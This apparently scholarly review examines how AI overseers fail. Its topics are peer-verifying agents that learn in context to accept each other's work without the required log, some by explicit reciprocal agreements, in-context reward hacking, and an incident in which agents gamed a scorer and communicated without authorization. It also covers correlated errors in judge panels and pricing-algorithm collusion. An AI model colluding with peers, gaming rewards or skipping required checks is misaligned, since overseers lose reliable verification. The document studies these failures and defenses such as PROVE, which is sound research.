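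The same opposition makes it harder for training to converge. In the product game from the section on GANs, the players spiral outwards because one is trained to increase xy and the other to decrease it. If both were trained to increase xy, they would not circle. Shared payoffs therefore make the dynamics simpler but may lead straight to a trivial optimum. Opposed payoffs prevent this, but training may then fail to reach the equilibrium, as it can in GANs.

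A gradient penalty or a store of old opponents may help with the circling, but neither can fix a judge that rewards the wrong thing. Barak reached a similar conclusion in the forum discussion. He preferred to give each model concrete, measurable goals rather than rely on a zero-sum game between a coder and a tester over the number of bugs found. This seems sensible when a program can confirm a bug, but it helps less with the questions people proposed debate for, because answers to those questions are hard to measure.

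The payoffs in a real debate may also be less opposed than they look. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and a debater loses 0.1 points for arguing carefully, perhaps through a penalty on length or on drifting from the reference model. If both argue carefully, each wins half the time and averages 0.4. If both are lazy, each averages 0.5. In a single debate, mutual laziness isn't stable, because a careful debater who beats a lazy one 90% of the time averages 0.8. But if the debaters meet repeatedly and remember what happened, each could stay lazy for as long as the other does. Even a small penalty that applies to both debaters can therefore restore the motive to collude that the zero-sum verdict was supposed to remove.

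## Can models come to approve each other's work without retraining?

Repeated debates could make two language models less careful even without retraining. An encoder or a GAN changes only when training changes its weights, but a language agent's behaviour also depends on its *context*, the text it reads before each reply. This can include the agent's earlier attempts, their scores and its own notes about them, so an oversight loop can fail as this record grows.

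### Learning from feedback in context

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave a model a numerical reward after each response, then prompted it again with all its earlier responses and their rewards. The responses improved as these accumulated, even when the same model supplied the rewards. The researchers describe this as reinforcement learning while the model is in use.

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, doubt that the rewards cause much of the improvement. They tested six models on four benchmarks, and the improvement hardly changed when they flipped the rewards, randomized them or left them out. The models seemed to learn mainly from their earlier attempts, as they would from any other examples in a prompt.

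Models can also exploit faulty feedback without any change to their weights, which researchers call *in-context reward hacking*. In *COBALT* (2026), models revised their programs in response to incorrect test cases, and even the latest models often exploited the errors instead of doing the task. Training on examples with faulty feedback reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

Many agents also write themselves lessons about what went wrong in one attempt and read them before the next. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, traces this method to Shinn and colleagues (2023). It warns that the agent stores each lesson on its own judgement, with no check on whether it is true. According to *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), such lessons can help on similar tasks but harm performance on others, especially when worded broadly, and the errors can accumulate as an agent stores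 more lessons.

### The peer-verification game

In Shi, Zhang and Yang's peer-verification game, described in the first section, two such agents check each other's work over ten episodes. Their tasks include deciding whether code meets its specification and answering questions from a database. Their instructions are to maximize their total reward while complying with the rule. The rule always requires them to reject the work, because the complete work log never fits into their five rounds of short messages.

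After each episode, both agents learn their score and whether each verdict was right before they write their private notes, called reflections.

Luo and colleagues report that Shi, Zhang and Yang found mutual acceptance in 93.6% of runs across ten models, counting a run if both agents accepted without the log in at least one of its ten episodes. The share of individual episodes with mutual acceptance was lower. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues set aside for testing, it ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6, which was the best at its own tasks, reached 82%.

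Mutual acceptance never appears in the first episode. In one run with Qwen3.6-27B, an agent twice followed the rule and rejected its partner's work, and each time it then learned that the work had been correct. By the fourth episode the agent had written, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and it accepted. The feedback confirmed its verdict. Its partner had learned the same lesson, and from then on both accepted without checking.

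This change depends on the feedback. Cahyono ran 15 pairs from each of three models for ten episodes without any scores or reviews of their verdicts, and no pair reached mutual acceptance. His version of the game used only code tasks and two rounds of messages.

### Why accepting pays

An agent gets 10 points for a verdict that matches whether its partner's work was correct, and none for a verdict that doesn't. In Luo and colleagues' runs, the partner was right with probability p = 0.87. Without the log, the expected points from one verdict are therefore

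$$\text{accept: }10p=8.7\qquad\qquad\text{reject: }10(1-p)=1.3$$

An obvious remedy is an extra penalty for accepting bad work. Luo and colleagues analyse this on a scale where a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. If accepting bad work costs a further λ, then accepting without the log has an expected reward of p − (1 − p)(1 + λ), and rejecting has one of 1 − 2p. Accepting is still better whenever

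$$\lambda<\frac{4p-2}{1-p}$$

If the partner is right 87% of the time (p = 0.87), rejecting is the better choice only when the penalty λ exceeds about 11. That is about 57 of the game's points, compared with 10 for a right verdict. If the partner were right 95% of the time, λ would have to exceed 36, and at 99% it would have to exceed 196. A fixed penalty would therefore stop working as the agents got better at their tasks. With a very large penalty, a few mistakes would dominate the learning signal during training.

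The calculation shows why a model would accept, but it doesn't explain why some models accept so much more often than others. All ten models solved between 82% and 92% of their own tasks, so blind acceptance worked well for all of them. Gemma 4 31B solved slightly more than Gemini 3.7 Flash, yet it accepted far less often. Models may differ in how firmly they follow an instruction when the feedback contradicts it.

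### From feedback to a looser rule

In the runs that Shi, Zhang and Yang published, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6-27B agents and all 100 Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote a reflection that relaxed the rule before they first accepted without the log. When a Qwen agent that had been rejecting wrote such a reflection, it accepted in the next episode 63.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% after other reflections. For Claude agents, the two rates were 97.2% and 0%.

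The same feedback could prompt both the reflection and the verdict, so the order of events doesn't prove that the reflections cause the change. Cahyono took pairs that had already settled into mutual acceptance and simultaneously deleted their private reflections and stopped their rewards. Both agents still accepted in 66% of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 90% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The reflections may matter more at the start, but by this stage the rest of the record was usually enough to sustain mutual acceptance.

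A smaller experiment suggests that the rewarded episodes are the part of the record that matters for GPT-6-Luna. Cahyono stopped the rewards without telling the agents and let them remember only their last five episodes. Mutual acceptance faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory and was gone by the sixth episode. With full memory, it stayed at 72% throughout. There were only five pairs, but the result is consistent with the agents having learned to accept each other's work entirely from what was in their context.

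Kwon and colleagues' finding about imitation can explain only part of this. An agent that copied its own past behaviour would keep rejecting, because it would have only rejections to copy, so something in the feedback must produce the first acceptance. Imitation could explain later acceptances, because once Luo and colleagues' untrained agents had accepted without the log and earned points for it, they accepted again in the next episode 98% of the time.

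Checking lessons before storing them would not necessarily help. A filter that kept only the lessons that raised an agent's score in later episodes would keep "accept when the log is missing", because this lesson raises the score. To reject it, the filter would have to test the lesson against the rule instead.

### Rewarding the evidence

PROVE, Luo and colleagues' training method, bases the reward on the rule. A program searches the messages for the text of the partner's log and records whether the complete log arrived. Each verdict then receives the following reward.

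| Verdict | Complete log arrived | Log missing |
|---|---|---|
| Accept correct work | +1 | −1 |
| Accept faulty work | −1 | −1 |
| Reject correct work | −1 | 0 |
| Reject faulty work | +1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting scores one point better no matter how reliable the partner is, so nobody has to tune a penalty. When agents can send logs, an agent that rejects everything does badly because it loses a point for each piece of correct work it rejects. Half of the training therefore used a version of the game in which agents could send complete logs.

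The method gives each action its own reward. A reflection receives the same reward as the agent's next verdict, so training discourages reflections that lead to unsupported acceptance. The steps an agent takes on its own task are rewarded based on whether its answer is correct. This protects the agent's other skills, since it uses the same weights to judge work and to do its own tasks. Luo and colleagues found that task success after four updates was 80.8% without the task reward and 86.7% with it.

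The fall in mutual acceptance from 65.0% to 1.0% of episodes, mentioned in the first section, took only 192 training interactions of six episodes each, and the agents still saw the original scores, which favour accepting. In the test runs, the trained agents were told 164 times that a rejection had been "wrong", compared with 50 times for the untrained agents, because they rejected more. After such feedback, the trained agents wrote a reflection relaxing the rule in 32% of cases, compared with 78% for the untrained agents. They acted on those reflections in the next episode only 9% of the time, compared with 72%. In one example, the untrained agent decided to stop insisting on the log, while the trained agent planned to ask for it in pieces.

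This failure can therefore occur while a model's weights stay fixed, but a model with different weights can resist it under the same feedback. It is unclear how far this resistance extends. It held when the rule was reworded and under both shorter and longer message limits, but Luo and colleagues tested only this game, where a program can check whether the required evidence arrived. A reviewer judging whether an argument is thorough enough has no such clear signal.

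They also paired a trained agent with an untrained one. The trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent with an untrained partner, so it didn't need a trained partner to keep to the rule. The untrained agent hardly changed, accepting without the log in 69.0% of its verdicts even though its partner rejected nearly all of its work.

### Is this collusion?

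Luo and colleagues use "collusion" for mutual acceptance without the log, adding that "nothing requires an intent to deceive". Their usage makes good practical sense. When this happens, someone who relies on two agents to check each other loses both checks, and both agents score higher as a result. The overseer needs to know about it whatever the agents intended.

The payoffs support the first section's suggestion that much of this behaviour is a trivial optimum of the scoring scheme. Each agent's score is the sum of the points for its own verdict and its partner's. If both agents are right about their tasks 87% of the time and neither has seen a log, an agent's expected score per episode is as follows.

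| | Partner accepts | Partner rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accepts | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Agent rejects | 10.0 | 2.6 |

Accepting adds 7.4 points whatever the partner does, so neither agent needs a promise or fear of retaliation to accept. The untrained agent's behaviour fits this reading well, because it kept accepting while its trained partner kept rejecting. If it had been accepting in return for acceptance, it should have stopped. The agents don't need to share a blind spot either, because they accept without looking at the work.

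An agent working alone can also learn to skip checks. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) reports that experience kept in context saved agents from repeating exploration but could encourage them to skip checks that the current task needed. Adding reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards increased inspection and verification.

Some behaviour in the game is harder to explain without considering the partner. The table shows that an agent also gains 7.4 points when its partner accepts, so it has a reason to seek an agreement. Explicit agreements preceded mutual acceptance in five of Cahyono's 15 Gemini pairs, four of his 15 DeepSeek pairs and none of his 15 GPT-6-Luna pairs. One Gemini agent proposed, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". Even after Luo and colleagues' training, the only episode of mutual acceptance followed a reflection in which one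 agent considered whether to "simply accept her task if she accepts mine". The term strategic collusion is meant to cover this kind of plan to reciprocate.

Another of Cahyono's experiments nearly separates the two motives. Once mutual acceptance had formed, he deducted 10 points for every acceptance without the log. The expected scores are then as follows, assuming that only the accepting agent loses points.

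| | Partner accepts | Partner rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accepts | 7.4 | 0 |
| Agent rejects | 10.0 | 2.6 |

Each agent now does better by rejecting, whatever its partner does, but mutual acceptance is better for both than mutual rejection. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a game in which cooperation needs some way to punish a player who defects. When Cahyono didn't explain the penalty, mutual acceptance continued in 66% of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 100% with DeepSeek and 98% with Gemini. Without the penalty, it continued in 83%, 100% and 100%, respectively.

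Agents sustaining a bargain would produce those results, but so would agents that had stopped paying attention to their scores, and the test lasted only four episodes. A message naming the violation cut GPT-6-Luna's rate to 19%, so the number alone seems to have been easy for that model to overlook. Cahyono's agents also kept accepting after he replaced their partner with a newcomer that always rejected, though in two of the three models they accepted less often. A bargain should have broken down at that point. A habit, or a belief that summaries are good enough, explains both results more easily.

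GPT-6-Luna agents also did not protect each other when an auditor questioned them. In another test, Cahyono had an auditor ask each agent whether the complete log had arrived, and warned that its partner would lose 10 points if it answered "no". The agents had accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work in those episodes, yet all 60 answers were truthful. Agents that had made an explicit agreement might have been more likely to protect each other, but the GPT-6-Luna agents made none.

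Cahyono thinks it is reasonable for models to start accepting each other's work in response to a rule that nobody can satisfy, and that the real problem is that they keep doing so. His evidence is that pairs that had been accepting each other's work could still use logs to judge it. When he made complete logs available and planted faulty work, they rejected the faulty work in 133 of 135 cases.

Luo and colleagues' results suggest that an impossible rule isn't the whole explanation. In the version of the game where logs could get through, the complete log reached the untrained agents for only half of their verdicts. When it was missing, they still accepted about 95% of the time. The rate is about the same under a looser check that ignores differences in log formatting. Agents seem to use a log when they receive one, but they also accept without one when the game rewards it.

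On this evidence, strategic collusion probably explains a minority of the pairs. The scoring scheme alone gives every agent a reason to accept, and much of the acceptance remained in most of the tests that changed the partner's behaviour. The explicit agreements are exceptions, but the agreement and the individual incentive both favour accepting, so we can't tell from the original game how much each contributes.

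### Motives in the July 2026 incident

The agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in took much more account of one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary of the investigation that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), identifies four contributing patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. As in the peer-verification game, the agents pursued a score, but some went on to work for the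 group's goals instead of their own tasks, which the game's scoring scheme can't explain. The incident also isn't a pure example of change with fixed weights, since OpenAI believes that the unauthorized communication began as a side effect of training agents to work together.

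## When is agreement between models only shared error?

Correlated error can lead two models to approve the same bad work even if they have never trained together or exchanged a message. It is hard to tell from the verdicts alone whether this has happened or whether the models have learned to approve each other's work, as agents did in the peer-verification game. Correlated error also weakens the common safeguard of replacing a single model judge with a panel's majority verdict.

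### Why voting needs independent errors

The case for panels rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows. With nine independent judges who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right whenever at least five of them are, and the probability of that is

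$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.8^k\,0.2^{9-k}\approx 0.98$$

If the nine judges all make the same errors, they always vote the same way, so the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as any single judge.

Real panels fall between fully independent and fully shared error. Suppose one yes-or-no question in ten is a trap that every judge gets wrong, and on the rest each judge errs independently one time in nine. Each judge is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is right only about 90% of the time, and adding judges can't raise it above that. When nine such judges agree unanimously, they are wrong 24% of the time, compared with about four times in a million if judges of the same accuracy erred independently on every question.

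Statisticians summarize this loss as an effective number of votes. If ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of n judges has

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The panel with trap questions has ρ ≈ 0.44, so its nine judges amount to about two independent votes. This effective number of votes measures how noisy the panel's average error rate is, but it doesn't determine how accurate the majority vote is. The panel's majority is still ten points more accurate than each of its judges. Similarly, *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 judge configurations labelling products for online shops had only about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge.

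*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

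Rewording the prompt or changing the sampling temperature made almost no difference, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the number of effective votes to 1.94. Choosing judges from different families barely helped, because their errors were almost as correlated (0.39) as those of judges from the same family (0.44).

Kohli attributes only about 7% of the gap to some items being harder than others, but measures difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item. A sentence pair that is easy for people can still mislead models, and the calculation would then count the models' errors as unexplained. So the result shows that the judges share mistakes, but it doesn't rule out the simple explanation that certain questions mislead language models in general.

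### Measuring similarity beyond chance

Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that removes this effect. They start with the observed agreement c_obs, the probability that the two models pick the same option if each samples an answer from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. They then calculate how often two unrelated models would agree. If p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and each question has m options, this chance agreement is

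$$c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+\frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}$$

The first term is agreement on the right answer and the second is agreement on a wrong one. The final score is the excess agreement as a share of the largest possible excess:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

It is 0 for unrelated models and 1 for models that always agree with complete confidence.

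Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right and always answer with complete confidence. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. If they are both wrong on 12% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on 9%, they agree on 81% of questions and κ is 0.45. If they are both wrong on the same 12% but always choose different wrong options, κ falls to 0.19. An earlier measure that only records whether each model was right is 0.5 in both cases.

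The formula assumes that unrelated models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, but some wrong options are much more tempting than others. If 70% of all wrong answers to a four-option question go to one option and the rest split evenly, two unrelated models that both err will match 53.5% of the time, not 33.3%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates a separate baseline for each question from the wrong answers of other models. That baseline is better for finding out whether two particular models have something in common that other models lack. A prediction of whether a panel will fail should still count agreement on the tempting options, because those options cause the panel to fail.

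### Judges favour models that resemble them

Goel and colleagues gave 39 models the same questions in multiple-choice and free-text form. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar the models were, and had nine judge models grade the free-text answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Controlling for the graded model's accuracy lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B scored its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B at 71% and Llama-3.1-70B at 67%, although Llama answered 51% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and Qwen2.5-7B answered 41%.

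This favouritism doesn't require a taste for familiar writing. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model's answers as the key for grading another's. The resulting score differs from the true accuracy by

$$P(\text{both give the same wrong answer})-P(\text{model right, judge wrong})$$

The first term grows as the model and its judge share more mistakes. A model that is better than its judge loses points through the second term, because the judge can't credit correct answers to questions it gets wrong itself. Kim and colleagues found both effects, with judges overrating weaker models and underrating stronger ones. Style may still have affected the results of Goel and colleagues' free-text experiment, but shared errors alone would produce the same kind of bias.

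Shared errors also limit what one model can learn from another. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, the stronger models improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes to begin with. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, derives a similar result for debate. If K is the best score that the better debater can reach alone and η measures the relevant knowledge that only its opponent has, the gain from debating is

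$$\sqrt{K^2+\eta^2}-K$$

With K = 0.6, an η of 0.1 adds less than 0.01, while an η of 0.6 adds about 0.25. Two debaters with identical knowledge gain nothing. But the formula assumes that debate combines their knowledge perfectly, and it concerns the best answer available, not whether a weak judge can recognize it. In Elasky and colleagues' work, critics helped some weaker judges even though the critics were copies of the models they criticized.

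### Do better models share more errors?

Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On a leaderboard with 71 of them, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, the figure other papers usually quote, compared with 33% for random guessing. On a larger leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, but random guessing would give 13%, so the excess relative to chance was greater. On both leaderboards, more accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared developers. Goel and colleagues found the same trend when they sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with similarly accurate models from other developers.

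The newest test, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), uses much stronger models to judge which of two responses is better. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Five small open-weight judges averaged 66% accuracy, with an error correlation of 0.20. Adjusting for how difficult the small judges found each pair hardly changed the result for the frontier models.

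Wrong reference labels could explain part of this. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and the judges' real mistakes are independent. Judges who score 92% would then appear to have an error correlation of about 0.43, because nearly all of them would be marked wrong on the mislabelled pairs. For judges who score 66%, the correlation would be only about 0.02. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly reversing labels barely affects the correlation, but they report this check for their weaker, open-weight judges, for which the calculation also predicts little effect. The 4% figure is hypothetical, but checking by hand the pairs that all the frontier judges missed would show how much wrong labels matter.

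On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the same three frontier judges had a correlation of 0.60 but agreed with the reference labels only 71% of the time. Three Gemini models had a correlation of 0.32, about the same as the small judges' 0.29. High correlation therefore doesn't always accompany high measured accuracy. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, with a correlation of 0.12 between the two best models and an average of 0.90 among the weaker ones. It covers only 62 tasks and scores degrees of deviation instead of right and wrong answers, so it is weak evidence against a trend seen across hundreds of models. Overall, the newer work supports the trend on standard benchmarks, but the trend's size and cause are uncertain. Hossain and colleagues found that a short run of GRPO training slightly lowered the correlation between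 judges, so that kind of training doesn't seem to be enough to produce the trend.

### What a better voting rule can correct

Knowing which judges share errors can change a verdict. Suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time, but three of them are copies of one model. The three copies vote "yes" and the two independent judges vote "no", so the verdict by simple majority is "yes". But the copies provide only one vote's worth of evidence, so if "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand, there is an 80% chance that "no" is right.

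Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, generalize this correction. An Ising model comes from the physics of magnets, where neighbouring atoms tend to align, and here it describes the tendency of pairs of judges to vote alike. If J_j is 1 when judge j votes yes and 0 otherwise, the log-odds that the right answer is yes are

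$$b_0+\sum_j a_jJ_j+\sum_{j<k}b_{jk}J_jJ_k$$

The first sum is a weighted vote. The second adjusts for pairs of judges who agree more when one answer is true than when the other is. If the dependence between judges is the same under both answers, the second sum is zero and only the weights need correcting.

With six judges and no labels for fitting the model, this method reached 90% accuracy at deciding whether a passage answers a question, compared with 80% for a simple majority vote. It raised accuracy from 69% to 79% on detecting toxic comments and from 60% to 68% on checking summaries. Kohli had less success with other methods. The stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with correct labels for setting the weights. The two results don't conflict, because Balasubramanian and colleagues used different tasks and a more flexible model, but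 together they make it hard to predict how much a new panel would gain.

No voting rule can correct a mistake that every judge makes. On the trap questions in the earlier example, all nine judges vote for the wrong answer. A good model of the dependence between judges would lower the confidence in a unanimous verdict from nearly 100% to 76%, but the verdict would stay the same. The 76% also can't be estimated from votes alone, because the votes would be exactly the same if the truth were reversed on some of the unanimous questions. The correction therefore requires either trusted labels or an assumption about how often judges err together.

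Questions that every model gets wrong are more common than average correlations suggest. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 frontier models all failed the same 3.3% of questions in one set. A standard statistical model based on their average pairwise correlation predicted 0.11%.

A panel's majority can be wrong even when one of its judges is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. Hossain and colleagues found that removing one cluster of similar judges would have corrected 104 of 319 wrong majorities on RewardBench. That count leaves out any correct majorities the removal would have overturned, and a real overseer would have to identify the cluster without knowing which verdicts were wrong. Measuring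 correlation across the panel may not help. When Hossain and colleagues altered labels so that a subgroup of judges failed together, the whole panel's correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the judges look more independent even though their majority verdicts had become less reliable.

### The baseline for collapse and collusion

All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one. An investigator who used independence as the baseline would therefore find overwhelming statistical evidence of coordination, even though the judges answered separately and the experiment involved no training. The baseline should instead be how often the same models, or similar ones, agree on the same questions before any joint training or contact.

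The firm from the first section, whose verifier approves thirty buggy programs, could check the same programs with a copy of the verifier saved before joint training. If the old copy approves 24 of them, collapse or collusion is needed to explain only the other six. But joint training may also have taught the prover to write bugs that the verifier would have missed from the start. To measure that, the firm would also need to run the old verifier on buggy programs from the old prover, and compare how often it approves programs from each prover.

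Some of the 24 approvals may come from bugs that are hard for any model to find, and others from a gap that the prover and verifier share. An unrelated verifier of similar ability from a different developer can help separate the two. If it also misses the bugs, replacing the firm's verifier with it won't help. If the current verifier approves bugs that its old copy reliably caught, a gap the models shared before training can't be the reason, and the firm has to find out whether the verifier lost the skill or stopped using it.

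## How have pricing studies told collusion from failed learning?

Economists face a similar puzzle with pricing software. When two sellers' programs both charge high prices, each may have learned that undercutting the other brings retaliation, or neither may have learned that undercutting is profitable. The prices can be identical in both cases, so economists can't tell from prices alone which explanation is right.

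Market data have the same limitation. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) describes Assad and colleagues' study of German petrol stations. In local markets with two sellers, margins rose by 28% once both had adopted pricing software, but margins didn't change where a seller had no local competitor. The software seems to have weakened competition, but the margins don't show whether it did so through collusion or failed learning.

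Many economists therefore define collusion by what keeps prices high. According to *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2018), colluding firms use strategies that reward a firm for keeping its price high and punish it for departing from that price. A seller that could gain by cutting its price but has never tried isn't colluding in this sense, and its high price is an optimization artifact.

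### A forced price cut

The best-known evidence for punishment comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They simulated two sellers, each with a cost of 1 per unit. In every period both sellers choose one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, and seller 1 sells

$$q_1=\frac{e^{4(2-p_1)}}{1+e^{4(2-p_1)}+e^{4(2-p_2)}}$$

The competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more that period by changing its own price, is about 1.473. The monopoly price, which maximizes their combined profit, is about 1.925.

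Each seller uses *Q-learning*. It keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of its long-run profit from charging price a when the last period's prices were s. After each period, it updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

Here π is the profit the seller has just earned, s′ is the new pair of prices, α is the learning rate, and δ = 0.95 is the weight on the next period's profit. The sellers choose prices at random at first, then increasingly pick the price with the highest estimate. They can't communicate, and nobody instructs them to collude.

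On average, the trained sellers earned 85% of the extra profit that monopoly pricing brings over competitive pricing. Calvano and colleagues then forced one seller to cut its price for one period and let both follow their tables again afterward. When both had been charging 1.78, the other seller responded by dropping its price to about 1.54, and the first seller charged slightly more than that. Prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven periods.

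The demand formula shows why such a cut loses money. At 1.78, each seller earns 0.323 per period. A seller that cuts to 1.62 earns 0.355, a gain of 0.032. But when both charge 1.54, each earns 0.250, so one period at that price loses the seller more than twice what it gained from the cut. Calvano and colleagues found that the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and they interpreted the rival's response as punishment.

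### High prices without punishment

A seller can also get stuck at a high price because it never tries a lower one. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, analyse sellers whose tables start at zero. If both sellers happen to charge the high price throughout their experimental phase, the entries for that price rise above zero while the rest stay at zero. Both therefore keep charging the high price forever once the experiments end.

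Chica and colleagues prove that this happens with positive probability. The same argument applies to the competitive price, so chance can decide where the sellers end up. But the proof doesn't show that this kind of failure is common, because its lower bound on the probability relies on one sequence in which no seller ever tries another price, which is very unlikely if the experimental phase is long.

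Correlated estimation errors can also keep prices high. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) discusses work by Banchio and Mantegazza on sellers that have no memory and choose between a high and a low price. Each seller updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged. When both charge the low price, both earn little and lower their estimates for it, so they may return to the high price together. These correlated errors can sustain high prices even though neither seller responds to the other's past prices.

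Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, studied *bandit algorithms*, which learn from their own actions and rewards and can't observe the rival at all. If both sellers charge the high price, each earns β, and if both charge the low price, each earns γ. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 1 and the other earns nothing, where 1 > β > γ > 0. Suppose that the rival makes the same choice in a share s of periods, whichever price the seller charges. The high price then earns sβ on average and the low price earns sγ + 1 − s, so the high price looks better when

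$$s>\frac{1}{1+\beta-\gamma}$$

With β = 0.6 and γ = 0.3, the sellers have to match more than about 77% of the time for the high price to earn more on average. Two identical programs with no randomness always match, so each earns 0.6 at the high price and 0.3 at the low price, and never observes the payoff of 1 from charging the low price alone. Douglas and colleagues prove that such deterministic programs always end up at the high price, while programs in a broad class that never stop choosing at random don't stay there in the long run. If the randomness fades, the result depends on what happened while the programs were exploring.

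This mechanism depends heavily on sellers behaving alike. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) found lasting high prices only when a small number of sellers all used the same version of certain algorithms. When sellers used different algorithms, prices quickly reached the competitive level. *Beyond Human Intervention* (Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz, 2025) found that high profits for every seller were hard to reach when sellers used different learning settings. However, Douglas and colleagues found that small differences between sellers may not be enough to prevent high prices.

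These studies show that sellers can reach high prices without punishment. They don't settle what happened in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, where the sellers could observe each other's prices and did respond to the price cut.

### An audit of 1,024 trained pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested the punishment explanation directly. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same simulated market for two million periods each, then froze the tables and switched off random choices. Their collusion index is

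$$\frac{\bar p-1.473}{1.925-1.473}$$

where p̄ is the average price. It is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. The trained pairs averaged 0.668, which corresponds to a price of about 1.78. The forced price cut also produced the original pattern. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their earlier level or cycle in 1,006.

For the *perturbation test*, they reversed the shock, forcing one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level for one period. The rival cut its price in 960 pairs, to about 1.51 on average, and prices then recovered just as they had after a forced cut. Epivent and Lambin had earlier found the same response to price rises.

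This shows that the response isn't specific to undercutting, but the response could still be punishment. Suppose that each seller charges 1.78 if both charged the same price in the last period, and the competitive price otherwise. Undercutting gains 0.032 but reduces the next period's profit from 0.323 to 0.223. No deviation from this rule is profitable, so the rule is a genuine punishment scheme, yet it punishes a price rise in the same way as a cut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a punishment rule can respond to any departure from the agreed price.

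They next asked whether the return to high prices was evidence of anything. Each frozen table specifies one price for every pair of previous prices, so two tables together determine the next pair from each of the 225 possible pairs. Play therefore ends in a fixed pair or a repeating cycle, called an *attractor*. In 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs of tables, play reached the same attractor from all 225 starting points. Prices in those markets would return to that attractor after any disturbance, whatever its cause.

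To measure how much of this came from training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran a *random-policy comparison*, repeating the price-cut test on 1,024 pairs of tables filled with random values.

| | Trained tables | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of starting points leading to the main attractor | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Trials in which prices returned after the shock | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average number of periods until they returned | 5.1 | 14.1 |
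| Returns that ended at an index above 0.3 | 94.2% | 68.2% |
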